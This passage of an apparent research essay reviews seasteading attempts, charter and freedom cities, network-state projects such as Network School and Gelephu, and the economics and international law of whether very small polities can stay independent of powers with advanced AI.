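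It does not take a great power to defeat a seastead. Michael Oliver, an American property developer, led a group that piled sand on two South Pacific reefs that lie under water at high tide, and declared the Republic of Minerva there in January 1972. That June the king of Tonga, which had fewer than 100,000 people, claimed the reefs and went there himself to take possession. Neighbouring governments supported him. Oliver had meanwhile fallen out with the man he had made president, who returned with a second group in 1982. Tongan soldiers removed them after about three weeks.

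The Thai case is the clearest test of the modern law. In February 2019 the company Ocean Builders anchored a tiny octagonal cabin on a twenty-metre steel spar off Phuket. According to *Performing freedom* (Simpson, 2021), it stood 12 nautical miles out, beyond Thailand's territorial waters but within its exclusive economic zone. Chad Elwartowski, an American Bitcoin investor, and Supranee Thepdet, his Thai partner, lived there on and off. The company planned to sell twenty more cabins nearby.

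The couple had decided not to tell the Thai authorities. In April the government declared that the project threatened Thailand's sovereignty, and the navy seized and dismantled the cabin. The couple faced charges that could carry life imprisonment or death, and fled the country by sailing boat.

Thailand had a strong claim to control the structure under Article 60, but the possible penalties were far too harsh for two people in a cabin. Elwartowski later wrote that he had briefly been "probably the freest person in the world". Simpson points out that the couple relied on friends for transport, supplies and rubbish collection, and remained citizens of their own countries.

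### Sealand and HavenCo

Sealand has lasted far longer than any of these. Roy Bates, who ran a pirate radio station, occupied an abandoned British anti-aircraft fort off Suffolk in 1967 and declared it a principality. The next year his family fired warning shots at a passing vessel, and an English court ruled that it had no jurisdiction because the fort stood outside British territorial waters, which then extended three miles.

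Britain extended its territorial sea to 12 nautical miles in 1987, which put Sealand inside British waters. It has left the fort alone since then, probably because removing its few occupants wasn't worth the trouble. Simpson is right to call Sealand unrecognised, although Friedman and Taylor credit it with a degree of international recognition. The family's main evidence of recognition is a German diplomat's visit in 1978 to secure the release of a prisoner, after a former associate of Bates had sent armed men to seize the fort. A German court found the same year that a man-made platform could not count as a state's territory.

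HavenCo tried to turn this odd status into a business. From 2000 it offered to keep customers' data on servers in the fort, out of reach of governments and lawsuits. It attracted perhaps a dozen customers, mostly online casinos. Its internet connection ran through the mainland, and its founders quarrelled with the Bates family over money and which customers to accept. One founder, Ryan Lackey, left in 2002, and the service was offline by 2008.

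No government shut HavenCo down. Most people who wanted lenient laws could rent a server more cheaply in an ordinary country that had them. Those who needed protection from a powerful state could not get it from Sealand, because the state could still pursue their staff, bank accounts and customers on land.

### Settlements by invitation

By 2014 the Seasteading Institute had turned to building in sheltered waters with a host country's consent. In 2017 it signed a memorandum with French Polynesia to study a floating island in a lagoon. An associated company, Blue Frontiers, planned to raise money by selling its own cryptocurrency. The project needed a new special economic zone, part on land and part on water.

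Many people in Teva I Uta, a district of Tahiti and one of the proposed sites, disliked the idea. Simpson reports that they feared losing access to the lagoon and worried about the suspension of tax and labour laws in the zone. Hundreds joined a demonstration. The project became an issue in the 2018 territorial election, and its backers eventually gave up. The lagoon already mattered to the people who fished in it, as the land beside Crawfish Rock did to its villagers.

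Ocean Builders moved to Panama after its escape from Thailand. In October 2020 its founders bought a 245-metre cruise ship, which they planned to moor off the coast as a home for 1,500 people. They renamed it *Satoshi*, after Bitcoin's unidentified inventor. According to Newser's *They Bought a Cruise Ship and Planned a Utopia. It Didn't Work*, the ship reportedly cost $9.5 million, and Panama supported the plan and would not tax the ship.

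That price came to about $6,300 for each intended resident. The pandemic had made cruise ships very cheap, but keeping one in use was much harder than buying it. Some of the ship's certificates had expired, and the company could not insure a cruise ship used as stationary housing. The captain, Peter Harris, told The Guardian that he knew within a week that he would resign. According to Futurism, he blamed insurers' reluctance to get involved with a floating cryptocurrency community.

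The company announced in December that it would scrap the ship in India, but international rules on hazardous waste prevented even that. Old Salt Blog's *MS Satoshi, Attempt to “Seastead” on a Bitcoin Cruise Ship Fails* describes how a British cruise line bought the ship and used it for tourist cruises again.

Ocean Builders has made more progress with single homes. Its SeaPod is a rounded house for two people that stands on a column about three metres above the water. When the first one went into the water in 2022, the company expected to have 100 ready for full-time residents by the following summer and to start on more than 1,000 others (Skirka, 2022). A later article on the website of Waterstudio, which designed the pods, mentions only one that guests could book, with others still under construction in the marina.

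These pods float in Panamanian waters, so their residents live under Panamanian law and have no more political freedom than they would in a house on shore.

### Why the attempts failed

Another project, Blueseed, failed before it had a ship because it could not raise enough money. It planned to anchor the ship near Silicon Valley so that foreign entrepreneurs could meet investors without an American work visa. The failures, including Blueseed, fall roughly into the following groups.

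| Cause | Decisive for | Contributed to |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Rose Island, Minerva, the Thai cabin | |
| Local opposition | French Polynesia | |
| Insurance | *Satoshi* | |
| Money | HavenCo, Blueseed | |
| Law | | The Thai cabin (no permit), *Satoshi* (expired certificates) |
| Internal disputes | | Minerva, HavenCo |

The three projects that states removed had all tried to operate without a host state. No state used force against the projects that had a host's support, but these depended on local voters, insurers and investors. Asking permission seems to make a seastead physically safer, but it means giving up the independence that made it attractive.

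There are too few cases to be sure of this, and most of the founders were amateurs with little money. A better-funded group could hire maritime lawyers, buy a sound ship and insure it properly, but more money would not necessarily protect the group from force. Britain, which can ignore a family on a rusting fort, would probably respond to 50,000 people and a large bank just outside its waters.

Friedman and Taylor see this danger and write that seasteads would have little chance if the world's governments opposed them. They advise founders to avoid any business that enrages coastal states, such as anonymous digital banking, which criminals could use to launder money. But the businesses that governments restrict most heavily also have the best reason to pay for going to sea. A seastead therefore needs a business that laws on land make expensive but that no powerful state minds losing control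 of. Medical treatment might qualify, though Próspera already offers it on an island with an airport, which is easier to reach.

### Waves, supplies and price

Seasteaders can borrow much of their engineering from the oil industry. A boat rides on the surface and moves with every wave. A spar is a long, weighted column that floats upright, with most of its bulk below the surface, where the water moves less. In deep water, the motion at depth *z* is this fraction of the motion at the surface:

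e^(−2π*z*/*L*)

where *L* is the distance from one wave crest to the next. Short waves that arrive every five seconds have crests about 39 metres apart. Twenty metres down, roughly the length of the Thai spar, the water moves only about 4 percent as much as at the surface. Ocean swell that arrives every ten seconds has crests about 156 metres apart, and at the same depth the motion is still 45 percent. A column would have to reach down 57 metres to bring it below 10 percent.

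A cabin that is comfortable on a calm day near Phuket could therefore be miserable, or unsafe, in the open Atlantic. Oil companies build spars more than 100 metres long, but they can pay for them by selling oil. Seasteads can also gain stability by being very large, but one family cannot tow away a platform it shares with hundreds of others. So the small homes that a family could move, which best fit Friedman and Taylor's argument, are the least suited to the high seas.

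Salt water also corrodes steel, and barnacles and seaweed grow on anything that stays in it. Cruise ships go into dry dock every few years for this reason. A permanent platform would need divers to maintain it in the water, or somewhere else for its residents to live while it was in dry dock.

A settlement far from land would have to ship in food, medicine and spare parts, but it could make its own fresh water. One person told The Independent that a mid-ocean settlement would have to import everything, because there are few fish there and desalination takes energy. However, a modern plant uses only around 3.5 kilowatt-hours to turn a cubic metre of seawater into fresh water. A thousand people who each use 150 litres a day would need about 525 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much electricity as 18 American homes use. At 200 nautical miles from shore, a supply boat travelling at 12 knots would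 take nearly 17 hours each way, which is too long for a patient with a burst appendix to wait.

Friedman and Taylor expected early seastead space to cost about as much as property in large American cities and to become cheaper with scale. SeaPods were priced at $295,000 to $1.5 million in 2022, according to Skirka. If every version had around 75 square metres of living space, that is about $4,000 to $20,000 per square metre. Apartments in Manhattan typically sell for around $15,000 per square metre, and those in Panama City for a small fraction of that.

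The most expensive pods therefore cost more than property in Manhattan, before any spending on boats and repairs, and they float in a sheltered bay. A home that could survive on the high seas would presumably cost more. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Radical Vision or Dystopian Future* notes that seasteaders now promote floating cities as refuges from rising seas, although only wealthy people could afford the designs. Mass production might lower prices, but nobody has yet sold enough of these homes to find out.

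### Seasteading in 2026

Friedman predicted floating clinics within three to six years, small communities on platforms within ten, and cities of millions within a few decades, according to *The disastrous voyage of Satoshi, the world's first cryptocurrency cruise ship* (Elmhirst, 2021). The first two deadlines have passed unmet. Impunity Observer reports that Friedman and Peter Thiel, an early funder of the Seasteading Institute, have turned to charter cities on land.

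The movement still has working prototypes. The Seasteading Institute's *Seasteads on two sides of the world* describes the recent launches of ArkPad's modular floating home in the Philippines, which is meant to support a fish farm, and Ocean Builders' AlphaDeep in Panama, which is designed for the higher waves outside territorial waters. Rüdiger Koch, the president of Ocean Builders, spent 120 days in AlphaDeep's underwater chamber and came up in January 2025. His stay is good evidence that the chamber is habitable with help from shore, but the chamber was off the coast of Panama and only 11 metres down.

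Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus and co-founded the weapons maker Anduril, has much more money. On 17 November 2026 he disclosed SLAB, a project he had been developing since he sold Oculus in 2014. He and a few friends funded it in 2017 at a valuation of $1 billion. He wants it to last 1,000 years, cost less than land and house industries such as metal processing, oil refining and medical research. He admits it has a long way to go.

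Palmer Luckey's planned seastead, SLAB, sounds more like a platform under federal law than the sovereign state described in TechSpot's *Palmer Luckey plans to build a sovereign city at sea* (2026). In a post quoted in Fox and Lion's *Palmer Luckey reveals SLAB seastead for U.S. industry* (2026), Luckey says he wants to escape "state/local laws" and make America stronger. Even escaping state law may be hard if SLAB is attached to the American seabed, because under a 1953 statute, the law of the nearest state fills gaps in federal law on such structures. But a project that the US government sees as useful is much more likely to succeed than one that declares independence.

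Other plans are further from being built. *Someone Wants to Build a Nuclear-Powered Floating City for 80,000 People* (Fike, 2026) describes the Freedom Ship, a proposal from the 1990s that now includes schools, a stadium and eight helipads. Nobody has started to build it. But large structures on the open ocean are attracting substantial funding when they have a clear customer. *China to Build Self-Propelled Floating Marine Research Island* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that a Chinese order for the island was signed in October. In December, *Portland’s Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers* (Turoczy, 2026) reported that investors had put another $250 million into the company's floating data centres.

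Some seasteaders have given up on sovereignty because of the legal problem. Atlas Island, a group with about 400 online members, plans to start with boats in marinas and move gradually offshore. It would register under a flag of convenience, the flag of a country that accepts foreign-owned ships on easy terms. The Seasteading Institute wants to set up its own classification society, a body that inspects vessels and certifies them as sound, and to work with a private flag registry.

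This is a sensible plan, since *Satoshi* failed because it lacked certificates and insurance. Insurers may not trust an inspector that seasteaders created for themselves, but a few years of safe operation could change their minds. The seastead would still depend on the country whose flag it flew. That country would probably be small, and an AI power that wanted the seastead gone could pressure it to remove the seastead from its register.

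## Which newer projects are being tried, and what have they obtained?

Founders of projects on land often announce new countries or cities of millions. So far, governments have given them anything from nothing, to an ordinary business licence, to a separate legal system in Bhutan.

### The network state

Many private projects borrow their plan from Balaji Srinivasan, an investor in Pronomos Capital and a former chief technology officer of Coinbase. His 2022 book *The Network State* proposes starting with an online community that shares a purpose. The community would buy scattered pieces of land around the world, then ask existing states for recognition once it had enough people and money to be taken seriously. Próspera's founders, by contrast, bought land first and then looked for residents.

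The book divides the plan into seven steps.

| Step | How far groups have got |
|---|---|
| Found an online community | Several have done this |
| Get the members to act together | Some have, mostly by organising events and companies |
| Build trust in person and an economy in cryptocurrency | Partly, through shared housing and "pop-up cities" that last a few weeks |
| Buy land or buildings together | Little; most groups rent |
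| Link the sites into one network | A few groups have run sites in more than one country |
| Publish a census that outsiders can check on a blockchain | No group has a census that states accept |
| Win diplomatic recognition | None |

Srinivasan thinks the last step, recognition by existing states, is possible because small states already make unusual deals with companies and adopt new technologies. Tuvalu earns money from its .tv web addresses, and El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender. But a state can sell web addresses to a company without recognizing it as a state. Until the community is recognized, the houses it buys remain subject to the laws of the countries they are in.

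One clear advantage of scattered land is that the community survives if a government closes one site, whereas Honduras might end Próspera's community by closing Próspera. Srinivasan's own project tested this advantage in 2026.

### Praxis and Greenland

Praxis, which Dryden Brown and Charlie Callinan founded in 2019, has attracted a large online following and claimed tens of thousands of members, but it has no city. In October 2024 it announced up to $525 million in financing, but most of it depended on reaching milestones, so Praxis could not freely spend it on land.

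Brown visited Greenland in 2024 and later wrote online that he had gone there to try to buy it. Greenland does not allow private ownership of land, so people and companies can get only the right to use a plot. Its roughly 57,000 inhabitants elect their own government, under Danish sovereignty.

Trump's wish to acquire Greenland made the idea of building a new city there seem less eccentric. Reuters reported in April 2025 that American investors were promoting a lightly regulated city on the island, with AI, driverless vehicles, space launches and small nuclear reactors. Ken Howery, Trump's choice for ambassador to Denmark, reportedly took the idea seriously. In a poll that January, 85 percent of Greenlanders opposed joining the United States. A city that depended on Washington taking the island first would also be a poor way to escape a powerful state.

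In 2025 Praxis announced another plan, for a city of space and defence companies near the Vandenberg military base in California. Praxis is not known to have obtained any land or legal powers through either plan.

### Freedom cities in the United States

Freedom cities would be new cities on American federal land, exempt from many of the laws that apply around them. In March 2023, as part of his *Agenda47* campaign proposals, Donald Trump called for a contest to charter up to ten. PolitiFact's *Create deregulated "freedom cities" on federal land* records his promise of an "ultra-streamlined federal regulatory framework" for them.

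In a speech quoted by TheBlaze, Trump said he wanted to use half of one percent of federal land. The federal government owns about 640 million acres, so dividing that share among ten cities would give each about 1,300 square kilometres, slightly more than Romer wanted for a charter city.

Several groups now lobby for freedom cities, and some of them have ties to earlier charter cities. Mark Lutter, who founded the Charter Cities Institute, is a member of the Frontier Foundation (2024), which announced its support after Trump won the election. The Charter Cities Institute's *Freedom Cities* (2025) presents the cities as a way to speed up American innovation by cutting regulation. Trey Goff, Próspera's chief of staff, belongs to another group, the Freedom Cities Coalition, according to heise online's *Unregulated tech tests*.

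These groups disagree on how much land the cities need. Bloomberg Government's *‘Freedom Cities’ Push on Public Land Gains Viability Under Trump* (2025) cites a Frontier Foundation memo that puts the average city at 50,000 acres, or about 78 square miles. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wants the government to privatise 850 square miles for 3 million homes and, later, 20 freedom cities. At the Frontier Foundation's average, the 20 cities alone would need almost twice that area.

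Supporters want to waive many laws, including the federal tax code, the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act, the main laws on wages and workplace safety, and the Affordable Care Act, which regulates health insurance. State law would mostly not apply inside the city either.

Tom W. Bell, a law professor at Chapman University who works with the Frontier Foundation, bases this on the property clause of the US Constitution, which lets Congress make rules for federal land. Under his plan, companies and individuals would receive title to their plots, but the federal government would keep ultimate ownership and therefore the power to set rules. The secretaries of Commerce, Treasury and the Interior would govern the cities. States would have about as little authority there as on a military base, and the federal government would pay them to maintain the infrastructure around the cities.

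Andrew Mergen, who teaches environmental law at Harvard, told Bloomberg Government that Congress has often exempted individual projects from environmental statutes. He thinks it could lawfully exempt whole cities too, though that would be on a much larger scale.

The Nerd Reich's article *Network State Unveils Push for Corporate Dystopia Cities* objects that freedom cities would be "cities without democracy", in which owners would hold all the power. That may go slightly too far, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that people living in a federal enclave in Maryland could vote in the state's elections, and residents of a freedom city might have the same right. But under Bell's plan, the state officials they elected would have hardly any say over the city.

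Rule by cabinet secretaries should also worry investors. A new president could replace all three secretaries on the first day in office, and the replacements might dislike the idea. Investors would still have their property rights, but they might lose the light regulation.

No law has created a freedom city. Large transfers of federal land require an act of Congress, and political opinion has been moving against them. In June 2025 Senate Republicans dropped a plan to sell public land as part of a budget bill after Republicans from western states objected. A year later, *Bipartisan group in Congress pitches bill to block 'backdoor' public lands sales* (Cohen, 2026) described a bill that would stop Congress from approving such sales through budget bills, which need only a simple majority.

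PolitiFact rated Trump's promise of freedom cities "Stalled" in February 2026, after finding no public mention of them by him since 2023. His officials may still be interested in selling federal land for housing, but that would be a much smaller change because residents would live under the same laws as their neighbours.

Local opinion is mixed. In Deschutes County, Oregon, one of the suggested sites, county commissioner Patti Adair thought a freedom city could work. Her colleague Phil Chang answered that the county has plenty of land but lacks pipes, roads and builders, which waiving the Endangered Species Act won't supply.

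### Network School in Malaysia and Kazakhstan

Srinivasan opened Network School in 2024 in a hotel in Forest City, a largely empty Chinese development in the Malaysian state of Johor, across the water from Singapore. CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026) reports a first intake of 128 people. Members paid $1,500 a month for a room, meals, a gym, and workshops on technology and start-ups. Mustaffa (2026), in *Network School*, found about 200 members there in July 2026, and those who talked believed in the network state.

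The members would talk only anonymously. According to Mustaffa, they had reportedly been ordered not to speak to the press and risked expulsion if they did. The rule is awkward for a community that hopes to become a country, because a landlord can usually ask for this but a democratic government can't.

Malaysia had not given the project laws of its own. The project operated under a business licence from the local council, which proved easy to revoke. In July a Malaysian activist group alleged that Israelis were living on the campus. Malaysia has no diplomatic relations with Israel and bars Israeli passport holders without special permission, but Israelis with a second nationality can enter on their other passport. Immigration officers checked 266 people from 40 countries, and their papers appeared to be in order.

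The council revoked the licence on 21 July anyway. According to *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron* (Ang, 2026), the council said Network School had broken the licence's conditions and used premises licensed as an office for other activities. The breach may well have been real, but Network School had operated for about two years without much trouble, and the council acted only once the project had become a national scandal.

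The book had also provoked opposition, which was predictable because Srinivasan had said publicly that he hoped to found a new country. AsiaOne's *Malaysia revokes licence of Network School in Forest City* (2026) describes complaints on social media that his plan for communities separate from existing states threatened Malaysian sovereignty. Johor's chief minister supported the closure and said that no investor was above the country's laws.

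Srinivasan had some economic leverage. Before the closure, he paused a planned expansion worth $122 million, according to CNA's *Forest City’s Network School says US$122m investment plan on hold* (2026). Daniele reported in *Malaysia’s Network School probe raises questions over openness to tech talent* (2026) that Srinivasan might also move his existing funds out of Malaysia. Local people told CNA that the members had been good for business. None of this saved the licence. The votes at stake probably mattered more to a politician in Johor than future investment in a nearly empty development.

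On 22 July, the day after the council's decision, Srinivasan signed a memorandum with the authorities in Kazakhstan. He promised a campus with faster visas, easier transfer of companies' legal registration, and active recruitment. Forbes.kz's *Технологический хаб для развития ИИ и стартапов создадут в Казахстане* (2026) reported talks that month on a technology hub in the Akmola region, which could later expand to Alatau City, a planned new city near Almaty.

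Network School Kazakhstan opened in the capital, Astana, on 4 September, 45 days after the Malaysian closure. The minister for AI and digital development attended the launch, according to Astana TV's *Network School Астанада ресми түрде іске қосылды* (2026). In November President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev met Srinivasan and welcomed the new campus (Kemelova, 2026, *Tokayev Meets Network School Founder, Welcomes Launch of Kazakhstan Branch*). Srinivasan also received a state decoration for his contribution to AI and innovation, according to *Президент наградил орденом основателя Network School Баладжи Шринивасана* (Брынюк, 2026).

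Kazakhstan treats Network School as a way to attract engineers and investment. It has announced no powers of self-government for the school, and the founder's medal does not amount to recognition of a network state. Srinivasan's theory held up fairly well on one point, since the community outlived the loss of its main site, but the organisation survived only because another government wanted it. Its survival did much less for a member who had settled in Forest City, or for a hotel worker there who had relied on the members' business.

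### Itana, Nevis and Gelephu

Some other projects have a firmer legal basis because a state set them up or passed a law for them. Itana, originally called Talent City, is a free zone near Lagos where technology companies can register and do business online. Destiny is a proposed city on Nevis, the smaller island of Saint Kitts and Nevis in the Caribbean. Its founder is Olivier Janssens, a Belgian-born early investor in Bitcoin. Gelephu Mindfulness City is a new region in southern Bhutan that the country's king announced in December 2023.

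| | Itana | Destiny | Gelephu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Licence under Nigeria's free-zone law of 1992 | A federal act of August 2025 allows such zones, but each needs its own agreement | A royal charter, with its own laws from December 2024 |
| Land | A plot in Alaro City, inside the larger Lekki Free Zone | About 2,400 acres, a tenth of the island | About 2,500 square kilometres |
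| Money | Venture capital, and a plan for a $100 million first phase | Private investors, led by Janssens | The Bhutanese state, including up to 10,000 bitcoin |
| Residents | Mainly companies registered online | None yet | About 10,000 in the existing town |
| Local objections | Villagers' disputes over land with the wider Lekki zone | Fear of a state within a state | Expelled families' claims to land in the south |

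Itana has the least autonomy. Its companies get tax relief, simpler registration and easier movement of foreign currency, but Nigerian courts and police keep their usual powers. Nigeria's 2025 tax reform has already reduced the tax relief by restricting the exemption for free-zone companies that sell much of their output to customers elsewhere in the country. The change may hardly affect a software firm with mostly foreign clients, but a payments company that serves Nigerians could lose much of the benefit.

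Janssens wants much more than that, including private courts for disputes in the zone. Opponents on Nevis, which has about 13,000 people, worry that newcomers with far more money would end up running part of their island. Supporters expect jobs and a hospital. Islanders can at least vote for the politicians who will decide.

The federal constitution also lets Nevis secede if two thirds of the island's voters agree, and nearly 62 percent did in 1998. If Nevis seceded, a zone there would have a new host state, and its founders would have to hope that the new government kept the old one's promises. Saint Kitts and Nevis also sells exit in the form of citizenship. Nuseir Yassin, an Israeli video-maker who appeared in a promotional film for Network School, once entered Malaysia on a Saint Kitts and Nevis passport.

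Gelephu has obtained by far the most. It covers more than twice the area of Hong Kong, and Bhutan's king has described it as a special administrative region with its own executive and laws. Its first statute adopted a group of Singaporean commercial laws and the financial regulations of Abu Dhabi Global Market, so companies there can use rules their lawyers may already know. Dubai did something similar, but Gelephu might eventually house more than a million people.

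The Gelephu project has no foreign guarantor and depends heavily on the king. His backing probably makes it safer than Próspera in the short run, because he is popular and doesn't face an election, but investors will have to rely on him and his successors for decades. The project also depends on India, which borders Gelephu and plans to build the railway that will connect the city to the outside world.

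Bhutan pledged the bitcoin in December 2025, when it was worth a little under $900 million. The country mined much of its bitcoin with hydroelectric power, so it already owns what it pledged and doesn't depend on an outside investor for it. But the price of bitcoin can fall by half in a year, and the contractors building an airport would still have to be paid the same amount.

Gelephu is not the empty land that Romer wanted for charter cities. Around 1990 Bhutan began to drive out more than 100,000 Nepali-speaking people, many from the south, where the city will be built. Most later resettled abroad, especially in the United States. Some still claim land in the region, and Bhutan's promotion of Gelephu as a city of mindfulness would be more convincing if the government settled those claims first.

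### Who pays, and what do they own in AI?

The private projects Praxis, Itana and Próspera share an investor, Pronomos Capital. Some of the fund's backers also have large interests in AI. OpenAI named Thiel among its donors when it launched in 2015, and his venture firm, Founders Fund, has since invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. He also co-founded Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armies and police forces. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral. Srinivasan used to be a general partner there, as Astana TV notes. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has invested in Minicircle, the gene-therapy company that started in Próspera, according to heise online.

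These connections do not prove that the investors want new cities as places to develop AI. Venture investors make many small bets, and Pronomos is a small fund by their standards. Thiel was also funding seasteading research years before OpenAI existed.

The overlap matters more to someone who wants to get away from the companies that control AI. Some of the people funding private exits would profit if those companies became more powerful. They may sincerely want more variety in government and also want the residents of every new city to use the same few AI models. It isn't clear which they would choose if the two aims conflicted.

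Itana and Gelephu are less exposed to this. Itana's partner for its first phase is the Africa Finance Corporation, a development lender, and Gelephu's main backer is the Bhutanese state.

### Do any of them offer AI developers lighter rules?

None of these projects appears to have obtained lighter rules specifically for AI developers. The Greenland proposal mentioned AI but did not lead to any law. Nick Allen, a founder of the Frontier Foundation, told Bloomberg Government that each freedom city would specialise in an industry, such as semiconductors, defence, drones, advanced materials, biotechnology or nuclear energy.

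Freedom cities could still matter to AI companies, because they would be exempt from most state law. A 2025 California law requires large developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A developer in a freedom city might argue that this law didn't apply to it. California would presumably reply that the developer still did business with Californians, and a court would have to decide.

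Data centres might gain more. Goff has said that builders in a freedom city could avoid environmental reviews, which can delay large projects for years. But AI companies have other ways to get federal land. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centres and power plants, without creating a new city or waiving state law.

The benefits Srinivasan has announced in Kazakhstan concern visas, company registration and recruitment. Network School's members are still subject to the country's national AI law, which President Tokayev signed in November 2025. Próspera goes further in principle, because a company there can propose its own regulations, and these proposals aren't limited to medicine or finance.

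The statutes Gelephu borrowed come from Singapore, which relies mainly on voluntary guidelines for AI. A developer who wants that approach can already find it in Singapore, which has a working airport and far more engineers.

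## Could a very small polity stay independent of powers with advanced AI?

Gelephu has more autonomy than any of the private projects, but it belongs to Bhutan, which provides its army and international standing. A polity that wanted to keep its own rules against every outside power would have no host country to provide these. It would need other states to recognize it as a state, enough money to run a government, and some reason for stronger states to leave it alone.

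### Statehood and recognition

Under the usual definition, from the 1933 Montevideo Convention, a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. There is no minimum size. Nauru, in the Pacific, has about 12,000 people on 21 square kilometres and a seat at the United Nations, so the city of 60,000 that Próspera's developer planned would have been big enough to be a state.

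Lawyers disagree about whether a place that meets the conditions for statehood also needs recognition to be a state. Under the declarative theory it does not, while under the constitutive theory it becomes a state only when existing states recognise it. Courts and textbooks often favour the declarative theory, but everyday life in an unrecognised country is closer to what the constitutive theory describes.

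Somaliland declared independence from Somalia in 1991. It has its own currency, army and elections, but no UN member recognised it until Israel did in December 2025. It isn't a member of the International Monetary Fund, so it can't borrow from it. Its banks also need a bank in London or New York to handle dollar payments, and that bank has to satisfy its own regulator about who supervises the Somaliland bank. Many banks decide that so little business isn't worth the effort.

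Travel and trade are also difficult for an unrecognised polity. Only Turkey recognises Northern Cyprus, so flights from elsewhere land in Turkey first. In 1994 the European Court of Justice ruled that EU countries could not accept export certificates from the Northern Cypriot authorities, which badly hurt the territory's citrus growers. An unrecognised polity also can't join most treaties. Próspera's investors could sue Honduras because Honduras had signed a trade agreement with the United States, but an unrecognised polity would have no such agreement to protect its own investors abroad.

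Joining the United Nations requires a recommendation from the Security Council and a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly. The United States and China, the two most likely AI powers, can each veto the recommendation. Taiwan manages well without a seat, and most countries accept its passports, but it has 23 million people and makes most of the world's advanced chips. A new town of a few thousand people would have much less to offer other countries.

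### The best size for a country

Even a recognised state has to fund its own government. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) explains the size of countries as a trade-off. Courts, embassies and armies have large fixed costs, so they are cheaper per person in a big country. But everyone in a country has to live under the same laws, and a larger population usually disagrees more about what they should be.

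In the simplest version of their model, people live evenly spaced along a line, and neighbours want similar policies. A country of *s* million people puts its government in the middle. The government has a fixed cost of *k* a year, and each person bears an extra cost of *c* for every million people between them and the capital, because its policies suit them less. The people at the edge are *s*/2 away and the average person is *s*/4 away, so the cost per person is

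*k*/*s* + *c*·*s*/4

The first part falls as the country grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel out, which means −*k*/*s*² + *c*/4 = 0, or

*s* = 2√(*k*/*c*)

Suppose that *k* is $10 billion and *c* is $400. The best size is then 10 million people, who each pay $1,000 for government and put up with $1,000 worth of policies they dislike. If the world becomes more dangerous and the fixed cost rises to $40 billion, the best size doubles to 20 million, because it grows with the square root of the fixed cost. The total cost per person also doubles, to $4,000. In a country that stayed at 10 million, the total would be $5,000 per person.

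For a polity of 10,000 people, the original $10 billion government would cost $1 million per person. Tuvalu, a Pacific country with about that many people, doesn't pay this much. It has no army and few embassies, and foreign donors pay for many of its public services. Very small states mostly survive by going without some public goods and relying on outsiders for others.

Peace and open trade make it easier for a very small polity to stay independent. A small country that can sell abroad doesn't need a large home market, and one that expects no invasion can spend less on defence. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, reports that size matters more for growth and income in countries that are less open to trade. Between 1946 and 2012, trade became much freer and UN membership grew from 51 states to 193, though the end of the colonial empires also accounts for many of the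 new members.

Small countries in turn have a strong interest in keeping trade free. Spolaore therefore thinks the world could settle into a stable pattern of either many small, open countries or a few large, closed ones. If AI powers built separate blocs and restricted trade between them, new small polities would find it much harder to support themselves.

A secession can also leave people worse off overall. Spolaore imagines three equal regions, where the majority chooses the policies of the middle one. Suppose a separate government costs $300 per person and a shared one costs $100. The outer regions will vote to leave if choosing their own policies is worth more to them than the $200 per person they save by staying. But the union saves money for all three regions, so it is worth keeping until that value reaches $300. At $250, the outer regions each gain $50 per person by leaving, and the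 middle region loses $200 per person.

Rulers who don't need their people's consent tend to prefer countries that are too big, because they gain taxpayers and can ignore complaints. In Spolaore's version of this argument, the share of the population he has to keep satisfied limits such a ruler. Advanced AI could lower that share. Even harsh dictators have needed the cooperation of many thousands of police, soldiers and clerks. If machines did most of that work, a ruler could rule more people against their will.

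### How states die

A state's survival depends at least as much on its neighbours as on its budget. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to cease to exist in any given year. Military and economic power did not predict well which states survived, which is encouraging for small ones. According to a review of Fazal's later book, nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 no longer do.

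In Fazal's explanation, a rival may take over a buffer state without being hostile to it, because each rival fears that the other will take it first and grow stronger. Both might prefer to leave the country alone, but neither can convince the other that it will, so one of them takes it over.

Iceland was neutral and had no army when Britain invaded it in May 1940 to stop Germany from taking it. American troops took over the following year. Things ended well for the Icelanders, who became fully independent of Denmark in 1944, but being peaceful, harmless and democratic had not protected them from invasion, even by a friendly democracy.

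Fazal also found that violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Invasions continued, and Fazal (2022) points out in *The Return of Conquest?* that some later invaders overthrew governments without changing borders. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York, but Venezuela is still a state. A small polity could survive in the same way but lose the laws its people had moved there for.

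Large conquests have also become rarer since 1945, while small, targeted seizures have continued, according to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*, a summary of the political scientist's 2026 book. Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, notes that these seizures tend to involve outlying places such as islands, or places where sovereignty was already in doubt. Many of the sites that founders of new polities choose fit this description.

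Borders become safer with age. Schultz finds that new territorial disputes between neighbours are exceedingly rare after two decades of peace. By his estimate, 80 percent of pairs of neighbouring countries have never had a dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. A new polity would have an unfamiliar border, and probably a neighbour that had recently owned the land.

The rule against conquest may be weakening. Fazal warned in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) that other powers may be tempted to copy Russia if it keeps parts of Ukraine, particularly if other countries recognise the transfer. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order*, American security commitments have helped to uphold the rule, but those commitments are at risk from President Trump's threats against Canada and Denmark, among others.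 Schultz is less pessimistic, pointing out that no settled border in Latin America came back into dispute during the Second World War, so a region can stay calm while the great powers fight elsewhere. A founder who accepts this would choose a quiet region over cheap land in a contested one.

### What protection costs

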